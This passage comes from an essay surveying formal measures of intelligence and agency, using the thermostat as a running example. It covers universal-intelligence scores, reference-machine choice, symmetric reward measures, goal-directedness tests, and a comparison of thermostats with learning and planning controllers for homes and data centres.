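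The thermostat's win also depends on the learner acting at random in 10 percent of rounds. A learner that gradually stopped experimenting would earn almost 1 in all four environments and would beat the thermostat on both machines. A wrong choice in these environments reduces an agent's reward by only 0.001, but in other environments a single wrong choice could lose an agent all its reward.

### A reference machine for any policy

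*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses such environments to prove a much more general result. For any computable policy and any margin, however small, there is a reference machine on which the policy scores within that margin of the maximum. The paper's example is a policy of doing nothing. A thermostat's switching rule is computable, so the result applies to it too.

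They use a version of the measure in which rewards count for less the later they arrive. The proof runs roughly like this:

1. Blend all the computable environments together according to their weights on some ordinary reference machine. A policy's score is simply the reward it can expect in this blend.
2. Now construct a special environment that behaves exactly like the blend for as long as the agent does what the thermostat would do. The first time the agent does anything else, the reward drops to 0 and stays there for ever. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell.
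3. Choose a new reference machine that gives the special environment a weight of 1/2 and multiplies all the original weights by ε/2, where ε is a small number. Every environment still has some weight, so the machine is a legitimate choice.
4. An agent that has copied the thermostat so far can't tell whether it is in the special environment, because its experience would have been the same either way. If ε is 0.01, the chance that it is there remains about 99 percent. By disobeying, it can expect to earn less than ε, so it should keep copying the thermostat as long as that promises more than ε.
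5. Because late rewards count for so little, only a limited number of steps matter much. If ε is small enough, the best possible policy copies the thermostat throughout those steps, and the two scores are almost equal.

Changing the machine doesn't make the thermostat more capable. Its score is no higher on the new machine than on the old one, but the highest possible score is lower because nearly any other behavior scores poorly there.

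A different choice of reference machine can give a foolish policy a high score in absolute terms. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to full reward forever or to no reward at all. If this environment has a weight of 0.999, any policy that starts with the right action scores more than 0.999, whatever it does afterwards. If the right first action is to heat, a heater stuck on would score very well. A version of AIXI designed for another reference machine would score very badly if it started with the wrong action.

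The proof shows that the equation doesn't rank anything until somebody has chosen a reference machine. It isn't evidence that thermostats are intelligent, since it also works for a thermostat wired backwards. Leike and Hutter concluded that the score is highly subjective, which is a serious problem for a measure that Legg and Hutter had described as objective. But someone could still defend the measure by giving a good reason to exclude the reference machines that favour thermostats.

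### Punishments, and a score of exactly zero

In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) proposed a condition, symmetry, that excludes many reference machines. They allowed rewards to be negative, so that an environment can punish an agent. Every environment then has a *dual*, which is the same except that all the rewards change sign. In the dual of chess, for example, an agent is rewarded for losing. A reference machine is symmetric if every environment is exactly as complex as its dual.

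Alexander and Hutter showed how to convert an ordinary machine into a symmetric one. In the symmetric machine, every program must begin with one of two keywords, POS or NEG. POS runs the rest of the program as usual, while NEG runs it with rewards and punishments swapped. Changing the keyword therefore turns any program for an environment into a program of the same length for that environment's dual.

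On a symmetric machine, every reward-ignoring policy scores exactly 0. The proof is short:

1. A policy that ignores rewards behaves in the same way in an environment and in its dual.
2. It therefore earns opposite amounts in the two. If it earns 0.3 in one, it earns −0.3 in the other.
3. The two environments have the same complexity, so they have the same weight.
4. The two amounts cancel, and the same thing happens for every other pair, which leaves a total of 0.

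We can repeat the toy example with signed rewards by giving each right choice a reward of 0.001 and each wrong choice a reward of −0.001. The thermostat's total reward is now 1 in the room, −1 in the reverse and 0 in the other two environments. The table learner is right 95 percent of the time and wrong 5 percent, so its total is 0.9 in every environment. The reverse is the dual of the room because it rewards exactly the choices that the room punishes. Likewise, "always stop" is the dual of "always heat".

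| Complexities | Symmetric? | Thermostat | Random agent | Table learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0.675 |
| 1, 7, 7, 7 | No | 0.492 | 0 | 0.471 |
| 2, 2, 7, 7 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0.464 |

The machine on which the thermostat beat the learner isn't symmetric, because the room takes 1 bit to describe on it and the room's reverse takes 7. The third machine also makes the room much simpler than "always heat" and "always stop", but it is symmetric, so the reverse is just as simple and the thermostat's advantage disappears.

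Scores can also be negative. A learner that sought punishments as skilfully as the table learner seeks rewards would score −0.675 on the first machine. Alexander and Hutter suggest that we might still call such an agent intelligent, since getting every question wrong on a true-or-false test takes as much knowledge as getting every one right. They therefore consider the absolute value of the score an equally valid measure. The thermostat scores 0 on both measures.

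They argue for symmetry on the grounds that treating positive numbers as good for the agent is only a convention. Researchers in a more pessimistic universe might have adopted the opposite one, and their environments would be no less valid than ours. In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) added that it seemed reasonable to expect a measure of intelligence to give 0 to any agent that ignores rewards. They proved that if a measure of this kind gives 0 to every agent whose behaviour stays the same when rewards and punishments are swapped, it must also be fully symmetric, giving opposite scores to every agent and its reward-swapped twin.

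### The chess program scores zero too

Neither paper discusses thermostats or Deep Blue, but the result implies that this version of universal intelligence doesn't distinguish a thermostat from a chess program that ignores its reward signal. Deep Blue chooses its moves by examining the position on the board. If nothing in the program reads the reward signal, it plays to win even when the environment rewards losing. On a symmetric machine it therefore scores exactly 0, the same as a thermostat, a thermostat wired backwards and a heater with its switch jammed on.

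Alexander and Hutter point out that one could measure chess intelligence by using a reference machine on which chess-related environments are the easiest to program. If that machine is symmetric, environments that reward losing at chess must be as easy to program as those that reward winning, so Deep Blue still scores 0. Deep Blue can score well on an asymmetric machine, but a thermostat can also score well on one where room environments are the easiest to program.

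A system can score 0 and still have useful abilities. If Kasparov played without ever finding out whether he was being rewarded for winning or for losing, his policy would ignore rewards and he would also score 0, even though he understands a great deal about chess. The symmetric measure tests whether an agent can learn from rewards what it is supposed to do. That is close to definitions of intelligence based on the ability to learn, which the thermostat and Deep Blue both lack completely.

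The result is less awkward given that Legg and Hutter meant their equation to measure general intelligence and already thought that Deep Blue had very little. They would probably not mind seeing it ranked next to a thermostat. But many people would say that Deep Blue has some narrow intelligence and that a thermostat has little or none, and the symmetric measure can't capture that difference.

### Looking for a natural reference machine

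The original measure could still give the two devices different scores if researchers agreed on a reference machine. Leike and Hutter called the machines in their own proofs unnatural and considered several ways to exclude them. One is to require that an acceptable machine and some ordinary machine can each imitate the other with a short program. This would do little to exclude the machine that favours the thermostat. If ε is 0.01, that machine can imitate the ordinary one with only 7 extra bits. A program for the opposite direction has to describe the ordinary machine, ε and the favoured policy, but the policy adds little length because few are easier to describe than a thermostat's. Leike and Hutter also point out that someone still has to choose the ordinary machine. They report that Markus Müller had tried to find natural machines by comparing how easily each one simulates the others,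 but failed because the probabilities he was looking for don't exist.

A more practical approach is to choose a simple reference machine and estimate scores by running agents in environments. Legg and Veness (2011) did this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, using an extended version of BF, a programming language with very few commands. They tested a random agent, an agent that tracks the reward from each action but ignores its observations, several standard learning algorithms and an approximation of AIXI. Alexander and Hutter note that Legg and Veness had already used an initial bit to reverse the rewards, so a thermostat should score about 0 on this test, apart from sampling error.

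*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone could agree on a "Schelling point" reference machine, one that people choose because they expect others to choose it. Individuals could still write in their preferred languages and translate. This would make scores comparable, just as an agreed length for the metre makes distances comparable. However, the choice of reference machine might decide whether a thermostat scores higher than a learner, while the length of the metre doesn't affect which of two tables is longer. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives what it calls a partial answer to which machines are natural. A class of machines with desirable properties for prediction must not allow arbitrary weights. That would rule out adding an environment that permanently punishes any agent for acting differently from the thermostat, but it doesn't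 identify a particular machine.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) proposes a language model as a more surprising candidate. It treats a description in ordinary language as a program, which is shorter in bits the more probable the description is under the model. A description with a probability of 1/8 has a length of 3 bits. Hernández-Orallo used this method to build a test in which AI systems continue sequences such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia", where the pattern might be Mediterranean countries in clockwise order. The difficulty measure also depends on how long the model takes to carry out the description. Twelve language models took the test and generally did worse on the items the method rated as harder, with a correlation of −0.79.

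A thermostat can't take this test, but the idea could be applied to Legg and Hutter's equation. A language model's training text contains far more about heating cold rooms than about heating hot ones, so the model would probably encode the room in fewer bits than its reverse. The thermostat would then score higher than a random agent. It might also beat the table learner in the toy example, if the room's description were at least six bits shorter than those of "always heat" and "always stop".

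The thermostat's score depends on what makes a machine natural. If a natural machine favours no particular goals, it should be symmetric, and the thermostat scores 0. If a natural machine reflects what people know and talk about, it will make the tasks people care about simpler than their opposites. The thermostat then gets some credit for heating cold rooms, although it owes that success to its designers. A symmetric machine seems better for measuring an agent's own ability to adapt, while a machine based on human culture seems better for measuring how useful a device is to us.

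### Changing the weights or the tasks

Some critics object to how the measure weights environments, regardless of which machine is being scored. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that any set of weights assumes that we can compare all environments on a single scale. Ranking a thermostat against Deep Blue, for example, requires deciding how much keeping a room warm counts relative to playing chess.

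*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) avoids Kolmogorov complexity by using a finite list of weighted tasks, as the toy example does. This makes the score easy to calculate and the judgments behind it explicit, since a critic can inspect the list and dispute the weights. But a thermostat would get the maximum score if heating were the only task on the list.

Legg and Hutter's measure gives the thermostat no credit for doing its job with a single bit of memory, because they deliberately left efficiency out. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human being, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) observes that their measure ignores the agent's computation, and proposes counting the work a system does. This might be a good way to compare two thermostats, but it wouldn't give a thermostat credit for tasks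 it can't do.

Legg and Hutter now treat the measure less literally. With 12 others at Google DeepMind, they wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which uses the score as an informal guide to the range between human-level AI and superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice, and say that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could restrict it to tasks of "current and future human interest". That set would certainly include heating a room, but it would also include thousands of tasks that a thermostat cannot do.

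### Scoring the builder as well

Another reply is that we should test the training algorithm instead of the finished program. Genewein and colleagues say that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is with the algorithm that trains a language model, not with the finished model. The same could be said of chess programs. A training algorithm that rewards winning produces a program that plays to win, and reversing the rewards would produce one that plays to lose. Because the algorithm responds to rewards, it can score above 0 on a symmetric machine even if the finished program scores 0.

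Counting training as part of the agent separates a chess program that learned to play from a thermostat that nobody trained. It doesn't separate Deep Blue from the thermostat, because Deep Blue's programmers did much of what a training algorithm does in other systems. If we count the programmers, we should also count the engineer who designed the thermostat and the electrician who installed it. An electrician would wire the thermostat backwards if a customer paid for a room that was hot in summer and cold in winter, so the electrician and the thermostat together respond to rewards very well. But nearly all of their score would come from the electrician, who could earn it without the thermostat. Counting the design process as part of the agent also affects whether a thermostat is an agent at all, a question researchers have tried to settle with formal tests.

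## Formal tests of whether a thermostat is an agent

Since 2018, several groups of researchers, many of them at Google DeepMind, have proposed mathematical tests for whether a system is an agent, which roughly means that it pursues a goal. Most of the tests draw partly on Dennett's idea that we may treat a system as having beliefs and desires when this helps us predict it, but they give different results for the thermostat.

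### Comparing a rule with a goal

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description. A *device* description gives a rule for what the system does in response to each input. An *agent* description gives a goal, and predicts that the system will usually do whatever best achieves it. Orseau and colleagues start by treating the two kinds as equally likely, and then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

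P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

- M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over all the goals it might have.
- M_d is the probability of the same behaviour if the system is a device, averaged over all the rules it might follow.

In the most general version, shorter descriptions get more weight in these averages. A description of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ), as environments do in Legg and Hutter's equation.

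Orseau and colleagues tried a simpler version on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent description gave the triangle the goal of reaching one of the balloons. Each device description was a rule for how the triangle responded to its last move and to what was in front of it, which still allows more than 10^14 different rules. The numbers below measure how badly each kind of description predicted the triangle's path, so lower is better. A difference of 7 means odds of about a thousand to one in favour of the kind with the lower number.

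| Path | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with a probability of 0.92 |

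The verdicts depend on which goals agents are allowed to have and whether they can switch between them. The triangle that turned at walls might have looked more like an agent if avoiding walls had been one of its possible goals. The triangle that changed direction counts as an agent only because the researchers allowed agents to switch goals. Without switching, the agent description's number rises to 92.1 and the device description is the better one.

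Orseau and colleagues placed the thermostat "on the knife edge" between agents and devices, though they didn't run the test on one. The rule "If the temperature is below the set point, start heating" is about as short as the goal "Keep the temperature close to the set point." Suppose these are the only two descriptions and both predict every switch correctly. If they are equally long, the probability that the thermostat is an agent is 1/2. If the goal takes one bit less to describe, the probability rises to 2/3, and if it takes ten bits less, to more than 0.999. Further observation wouldn't change these probabilities, because both descriptions would keep making the same correct predictions.

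The dead band makes the goal harder to state. If the thermostat's goal is only to keep the room between 19 and 21 °C, it makes no immediate difference at 20 °C whether the heater is on. The agent description then predicts the heater's state no better than chance, while a rule that includes the stored bit is always right. After ten readings inside the dead band, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the thermostat is a device. The two descriptions would again predict equally well if the goal were to keep the room between 19 and 21 °C with as few switches as possible, because an agent with that goal would let the room reach each end of the range before switching, just as the thermostat does.

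AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, included a policy network that could play at a high level without searching ahead. After training, its weights no longer change, and it responds to a position as directly as a thermostat responds to a temperature. But a mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "It wants to win at Go" is very short. Orseau and colleagues therefore say there is a strong case for describing the network as an agent, even though it only reacts.

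However, this verdict depends on how we account for computation. A short program could in principle play Go by searching through every possible continuation, though it would take far too long to be useful. If only length matters, a device description never has to be much longer than the agent description, because it can consist of the goal and a general program for pursuing goals. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider penalizing device descriptions for running time as well. But agent descriptions aren't penalized for the time planning takes, so this could make everything look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest counting every bit of a goal's description twice.

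That correction would matter greatly for the thermostat. If the rule and the goal each take 30 bits to describe, counting the goal's bits twice lowers the probability that the thermostat is an agent from 1/2 to about one in a billion.

### A heater rewired to cool

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that comparing descriptions considers only what a system actually does. A rock might be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. They also point out that if a system makes only a single yes-or-no choice, its behaviour is already so short that no goal could make the description shorter.

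"Discovering Agents" proposes that an agent is a system that would follow a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. In its thermostat example, the heater is changed so that it cools the room. The installed thermostat doesn't adapt. When the room falls below 19 °C, it turns the heater on as usual, which makes the room colder, so the heater stays on. The thermostat is therefore not an agent under this definition. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have designed it differently, perhaps by reversing the switch, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

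Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into an experimental procedure. For a thermostat, the variables might be the position of the switch, the temperature of the room and the comfort of the residents. Each variable has a mechanism, which determines how it depends on the others. The experimenter alters one mechanism at a time and looks for changes in the thermostat's switching rule. Two further checks help to identify the goal:

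1. The experimenter disconnects the switch from everything it affects. If the switching rule still responds to the other changes, it wasn't responding for the sake of the switch's effects.
2. The experimenter makes the residents' comfort independent of the temperature. If the designers then no longer care how the heater affects the temperature, they wanted a warm room only as a means to comfort.

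The procedure provably finds the right agents, decisions and goals under certain assumptions. The agents must know about each change and respond to it optimally, and the experimenter must be able to alter every mechanism. Real designers meet these conditions only roughly. The procedure can't distinguish agents with exactly the same goal, so it would count an engineer and a householder as one agent if they wanted the same thing.

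Kenton and colleagues reach the same two conclusions about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Once training ends and the policy is frozen, the policy generally won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, so it isn't an agent. The training process is an agent, because it would produce a different policy in a different environment.

By this standard, AlphaGo's frozen network isn't an agent either. If the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won, the network would still play to gain territory. Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider how a system was made may seem inconvenient. But they think it's an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

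What counts as a change of policy is sometimes unclear. Suppose an engineer adds a rule that reverses the thermostat's output if the room keeps getting colder for ten minutes after the heater comes on. This thermostat could cope with the rewired heater. We could say that it changes its policy, or that it always follows one slightly longer policy. If we say the policy changes, a few extra components seem to have made the thermostat an agent. The first check might still exclude it, because a cold front could trigger the reversal even when the switch had no effect on the room.

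### Interpretations that are consistent

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) assume that a system's mechanism is known and ask whether it is consistent with the system having beliefs and acting rationally on them, regardless of how the system was made. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of the world. The paper builds on *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo et al., 2021), which considers beliefs but not actions or goals.

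To interpret a machine in this way, we imagine a world with hidden states, and specify how actions change those states and what readings they produce. We also choose a reward for each action in each state, and assign a belief about the hidden state to each of the machine's internal states. The interpretation must then meet two conditions:

1. Whenever a reading changes the machine's internal state, the new belief must be the one that Bayes' rule gives, based on the old belief, the action and the reading.
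2. The machine's output must always be the action with the best expected rewards, given its current belief.

Biehl and Virgo illustrate this with a machine that stores a number between 0 and 1. Like a thermostat with a single threshold, it takes one action if the number is below 0.1188 and another if it is above. The machine calculates the number from its previous value and the latest input, rather than measuring it. For example, one of the two possible inputs changes 0 to 0.25. We can interpret the number as the machine's estimate of the probability that the world is in a particular hidden state, because the formula it uses is exactly Bayes' rule for a certain imagined world.

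A thermostat that responds only to its latest reading easily passes Biehl and Virgo's test. We can say that it is certain of the reading, and that the reward is for heating a cold room and not heating a warm one. But their first condition, exact updating, excludes some interpretations that the regulator theorem of 2025 allowed. In one of these, McCarthy's three-state thermostat believes at 19 °C that the furnace is off, then forgets about the furnace at 20 °C.

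The beliefs in a consistent interpretation don't have to be true, because the interpretation depends only on the machine, not its actual surroundings. A thermostat connected to the rewired heater therefore keeps the same interpretation, but its belief about what the heater does is now false. Kenton and colleagues don't count this thermostat as an agent because it fails to adapt, but Biehl and Virgo could treat it as an agent with a mistaken model of the world.

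McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider only a system's behaviour and leave open whether a true agent needs anything more. They argue that even if thermostats aren't true agents, it is worth explaining in what sense they behave as if they were. In their framework, the environment sometimes produces a success signal, which the system can't necessarily observe. The system's goal is to make it as likely as possible that success happens at least once. A thermostat fits this framework if we imagine an inspector who will visit once, at an unknown time, and approve the house if it is between 19 and 21 °C.

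They found that every system behaves optimally for some imagined environment, though the interpretation may be trivial. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), they proved that a system's behaviour is the *only* optimal behaviour for some environment exactly when it is deterministic. The proof has two parts:

1. If a system sometimes chooses at random, its behaviour is a mixture of several deterministic behaviours. If the mixture is optimal, each of those must be optimal too, so the mixture isn't the only optimal behaviour.
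2. If a system is deterministic, we can imagine an environment in which success becomes impossible as soon as the system does anything different from what it actually does. Its actual behaviour is then the only optimal one.

Leike and Hutter used a similar trick to give an arbitrary policy a nearly perfect intelligence score. It lets us interpret a thermostat as believing that it must follow its switching rule exactly or lose any chance of success. We can interpret a thermostat wired backwards or a heater stuck on in the same way.

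McGregor and colleagues call this result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because it means we can't identify agents just by asking whether their behaviour is optimal for some goal. They think it challenges the kind of test that Orseau and colleagues proposed. That test has some protection, though, because it penalises long descriptions. Any description of the goal of doing exactly what the switching rule requires has to include the rule, so it can't be much shorter than the rule. McGregor and colleagues say they can't yet tell which interpretations are better or more natural, but they suspect the answer involves limits on a system's memory and other resources.

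Like McCarthy's ascriptions, these interpretations aren't unique, because a change in the beliefs can compensate for a change in the goal. In standard decision theory, different ways of representing the same preferences are related by fairly simple transformations, such as a change of scale. McGregor and colleagues say their interpretations can differ much more. For example, the same thermostat could be optimal for both the inspector and the environment that punishes any deviation, even though the two have very little in common.

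### Scoring a thermostat in one room

The measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a number instead of a yes or no. It is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. MacDermott and colleagues first choose a goal and imagine agents that pursue it with every possible level of success. At each level, they take the agent whose choices are otherwise as random as possible, so as not to assume anything else about it. They then find the imagined agent that best predicts the real system, and compare its predictions with random guessing:

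MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(D) − log(1/n) ) ]

- π is the system's policy, and π′ is the policy of an imagined agent.
- π′(D) is the probability that the imagined agent would make the choice D that the system actually makes, given the same information.
- n is the number of options, so 1/n is the probability of guessing correctly.
- Σ adds up the results for all the system's choices, and E takes the average over the situations it meets.

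Suppose the reading is equally likely to be cold or hot, and the thermostat makes one choice, whether to heat. The right choice has a value of 1 and the wrong one a value of −1. An ordinary thermostat always chooses correctly, so the imagined agent that best predicts it also always chooses correctly. That agent gives each of the thermostat's choices a probability of 1, whose natural logarithm is 0. Random guessing gives each choice a probability of 1/2, whose natural logarithm is −0.69. The thermostat's score is the difference, 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

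If the thermostat makes the wrong choice one time in five, the imagined agent that predicts it best is right 80 percent of the time. The average logarithm is then −0.50, and the score falls to 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues get the same two numbers for a mouse that moves towards a piece of cheese either every time or 80 percent of the time. Other devices in the same room would score as follows:

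| Device | Score for the goal of a comfortable temperature |
|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat | 0.69 |
| Thermostat that is wrong one time in five | 0.19 |
| Thermostat that chooses at random | 0 |
| Heater stuck on | 0 |
| Thermostat with cut wires | 0 |
| Thermostat wired backwards | 0.69 |

A thermostat with cut wires scores 0 because, by this measure, a system can't be goal-directed towards something it doesn't affect. McCarthy wanted to keep ascribing beliefs to such a thermostat, but this measure finds no goal in it. The thermostat wired backwards gets the maximum score because its behaviour is as unlikely to be an accident as that of a correctly wired one. MacDermott and colleagues mention that anyone who dislikes this result could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance. An ordinary thermostat connected to the rewired heater would then score −0.69.

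An ordinary thermostat gets the highest possible score for one choice between two options, but that maximum is low. The first move in Go has 361 options, so it could score up to about 5.9. Scores add up over many choices, so a system that makes more choices can score higher.

An easier goal gives a lower goal-directedness score. MacDermott and colleagues tested this with an imaginary agent that had to cross a grid without being blown off a cliff. When they widened the target area, the best policy for reaching it scored lower, because success was weaker evidence of goal-directedness. For the same reason, a thermostat would score lower for keeping a house between 5 and 35 °C than between 19 and 21 °C.

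The score also depends heavily on which variables we consider. A heater that is stuck on scores 0 for goals about the temperature, but 0.69 for the goal of having the heater on. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score if we allow its goal to be doing whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring only goals about things outside the system, such as the temperature of a room.

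Even then, we can't always use the score to distinguish a goal from a means. A theorem in the paper implies that if the thermostat affects the residents' comfort only through the temperature, it is at least as goal-directed towards the temperature as towards their comfort. To find out that the designers wanted comfort, we would have to study them, as Kenton and colleagues suggest.

### Does agency depend on the frame?

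Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that their results depend on the choice of variables, which they called a frame. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the point to agency in general. They start with four conditions for being an agent, and argue that whether a system meets each one depends on a choice:

- *A boundary.* We can draw the boundary around the thermostat alone or include the heater.
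- *Being the source of its own actions.* This depends on which causes we include in our description.
- *A goal.* We can interpret even a broken thermostat, whose output always sets the room to 20 °C, as having the goal of doing so. We need some further principle to decide which goals are meaningful.
- *Adapting to its inputs.* The thermostat's output changes with the temperature, but its rule stays the same. Either could be what we mean by adapting.

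A frame is a set of choices that settles all four questions. Abel and colleagues conclude that we can measure agency only relative to a frame, though they haven't yet defined frames mathematically or proved their claim. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) shows how much the choice of conditions matters. It requires an agent to appraise the significance of what it perceives. The thermostat fails this condition because it only compares the temperature with the set point.

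Abel and colleagues make a good case that these choices affect the verdict, but they call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. An engineer has good reason to consider a thermostat separately from the heater when she is replacing it, and just as good a reason to consider them together when she is working out the fuel bill. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that we might choose frames by how well they help us predict or explain a system.

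Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that measures of goal-directedness can't be objective, because they show only how well a model fits a system. In one of their less convincing examples, a mouse looks for cheese where there is none, so wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. A thermostat connected to an unplugged heater is in the same position. The 2024 measure gives both a score of 0, which seems right, since nothing they do could be evidence that they are pursuing the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available there, but this only confirms that the situation provides no evidence either way.

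Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about how precisely to specify a goal is stronger. A mouse might want any cheese, this piece of cheese or just to stop being hungry. A thermostat's goal might likewise be a warm room or only a warm metal strip. Looking inside the system may not help either. In a small experiment, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and found that another program couldn't tell from the networks' weights which task each had learned. The thermostat is an easier case because we can read its set point from the dial, but we still need to know what the dial does. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions.

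Depending on a frame doesn't make something a matter of opinion. A passenger sitting on a train is moving at 100 km/h relative to the ground and not moving at all relative to the train, and both are facts. Similarly, each test of agency has a definite answer once somebody has made the necessary choices:

| Test | What somebody has to choose | What is then a matter of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | The possible rules and goals, and how much each description costs | How probable it is that the thermostat is an agent, given its behaviour |
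| Kenton and colleagues | The variables, and whether to include the designers | Whether the switching rule would change if the heater cooled the room |
| Biehl and Virgo | The imagined world, the rewards and the beliefs | Whether the beliefs and actions are consistent |
| MacDermott and colleagues | The goal, the options and the situations | That the thermostat scores 0.69 and a heater stuck on scores 0 |

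When two tests disagree about the same system, both may be right. Attributing a goal to AlphaGo's frozen network makes its behavior much easier to describe, but the network wouldn't adapt if the rules of Go changed. The thermostat wouldn't adapt either, and attributing a goal to it barely simplifies the description because its rule is already so short.

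## What separates a thermostat from a narrow AI system

Some tests of agency classify a thermostat and AlphaGo's frozen network the same way, yet people call only the network artificial intelligence. Specifically, they call it narrow AI, which is a system built or trained for one kind of task, such as playing Go or cooling a data centre. A thermostat also does only one kind of task, so something else must distinguish them. We can look for that difference by comparing controllers that do roughly the same job.

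### Five controllers

An ordinary thermostat compares one reading with two thresholds and stores one bit. An engineer chose the rule, and nothing that happens in the room can change it.

Ashby, who later proved the regulator theorem with Conant, built a machine in 1948 that could change its own rule, the homeostat, and described it in *Design for a Brain* (1952). It had four units, each with a pivoting magnet, and the aim was to keep every magnet near the middle of its range. The position of each magnet controlled currents that pushed on the others. If a magnet swung too far to one side, a rotary switch in its unit stepped to another of 25 positions, which changed the strength and direction of the currents reaching that magnet. Ashby had taken the values from a table of random numbers, and the four switches together had 390,625 combinations. The switches kept stepping until the magnets settled.

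Ashby could reverse a connection in the homeostat, so that a current that had steadied a magnet now pushed it further away. The switches then stepped through combinations until one made the machine stable again. A similar device for controlling room temperature could eventually cope with a heater that somebody had rewired to cool the room. It would find its new rule by blind trial and error, so the room might get very cold several times first.

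A learning thermostat such as the Nest, which went on sale in 2011, records when the residents turn the dial. If Anna turns it down to 17 °C at eleven every night and back up to 20 °C at seven, the device starts doing this for her after about a week. It has learned the set point for each hour, but it still controls the heating by comparing the temperature reading with the set point.

A planning controller predicts what its actions will lead to. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested one in an occupied house in Indiana. Its model of the house is a single equation:

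C × dT/dt = (M − T)/R₁ + (W − T)/R₂ + H + S

- T is the indoor temperature, and dT/dt is how fast it changes.
- M is the temperature of the building's heavy materials, which store heat, and W is the temperature outdoors.
- R₁ and R₂ are the resistances to heat flowing between the indoor air and each of these.
- C is the amount of heat needed to warm the house by one degree.
- H is the heat from the heating system, and S is the heat from sunlight, people and appliances.

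Henzinger's room follows the same equation without M and S. Mulayim and colleagues estimated the fixed quantities from the house's past records and trained a separate program to predict S from the weather forecast and the time of day. The controller looks for the heating plan for the next 24 hours that minimizes the combined total of the electricity cost, a charge for the highest power demand and a penalty for every hour the house spends away from the temperature the residents want. It carries out the first hour of the plan and then makes a new one. It can start warming the house before the residents get up. The controller sends set points, rounded to the nearest half degree, to a thermostat that still runs the heat pump.

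Over a month, this controller cut the heat pump's energy use by 18.1 percent compared with a constant set point, after an adjustment for the weather. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 4.4 to 30.9 percent. In another month, a version that also updated its house model every midnight saved 20.9 percent (2.6 to 38.3 percent), but it kept the house cooler, and the residents reported discomfort three times. The residents had asked for 18 °C from midnight until six and 20 °C otherwise. Some of the savings in both months may therefore come from the cooler nights, which a cheap thermostat with a timer could also provide.

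The fifth controller cools the servers in a data centre. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) say in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* that most data centres still use conventional methods, such as a separate hand-tuned feedback controller for each cooling unit. Such a controller is a more refined relative of the thermostat. The paper's neural controller runs all the units in a server room together. For a room with 11 units, it reads about 80 values, such as temperatures and the servers' power use, and sets 11 fan speeds and 11 water valves. Controlling the units jointly helps because a fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed. Two fans at half speed move about as much air as one at full speed but use only a quarter of the power.

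The neural controller learned from records of the room under its old controllers, because experimenting on working servers was too risky. One network learned how the temperatures respond to the fans and valves. Zhan and colleagues then trained a policy to maximise a reward that penalises energy use and overheating. The finished policy turns each set of readings directly into settings. In 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data centre, it saved 14 to 21 percent of the cooling energy without breaking any safety limit.

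Google and DeepMind had started using neural networks for this job about a decade earlier. In 2016, their system recommended settings to human operators, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 40 percent cut in cooling energy from that work. By 2018, the system was controlling the cooling itself (Gamble and Gao, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers* reports an improvement of 12 percent at first and around 30 percent after nine months.

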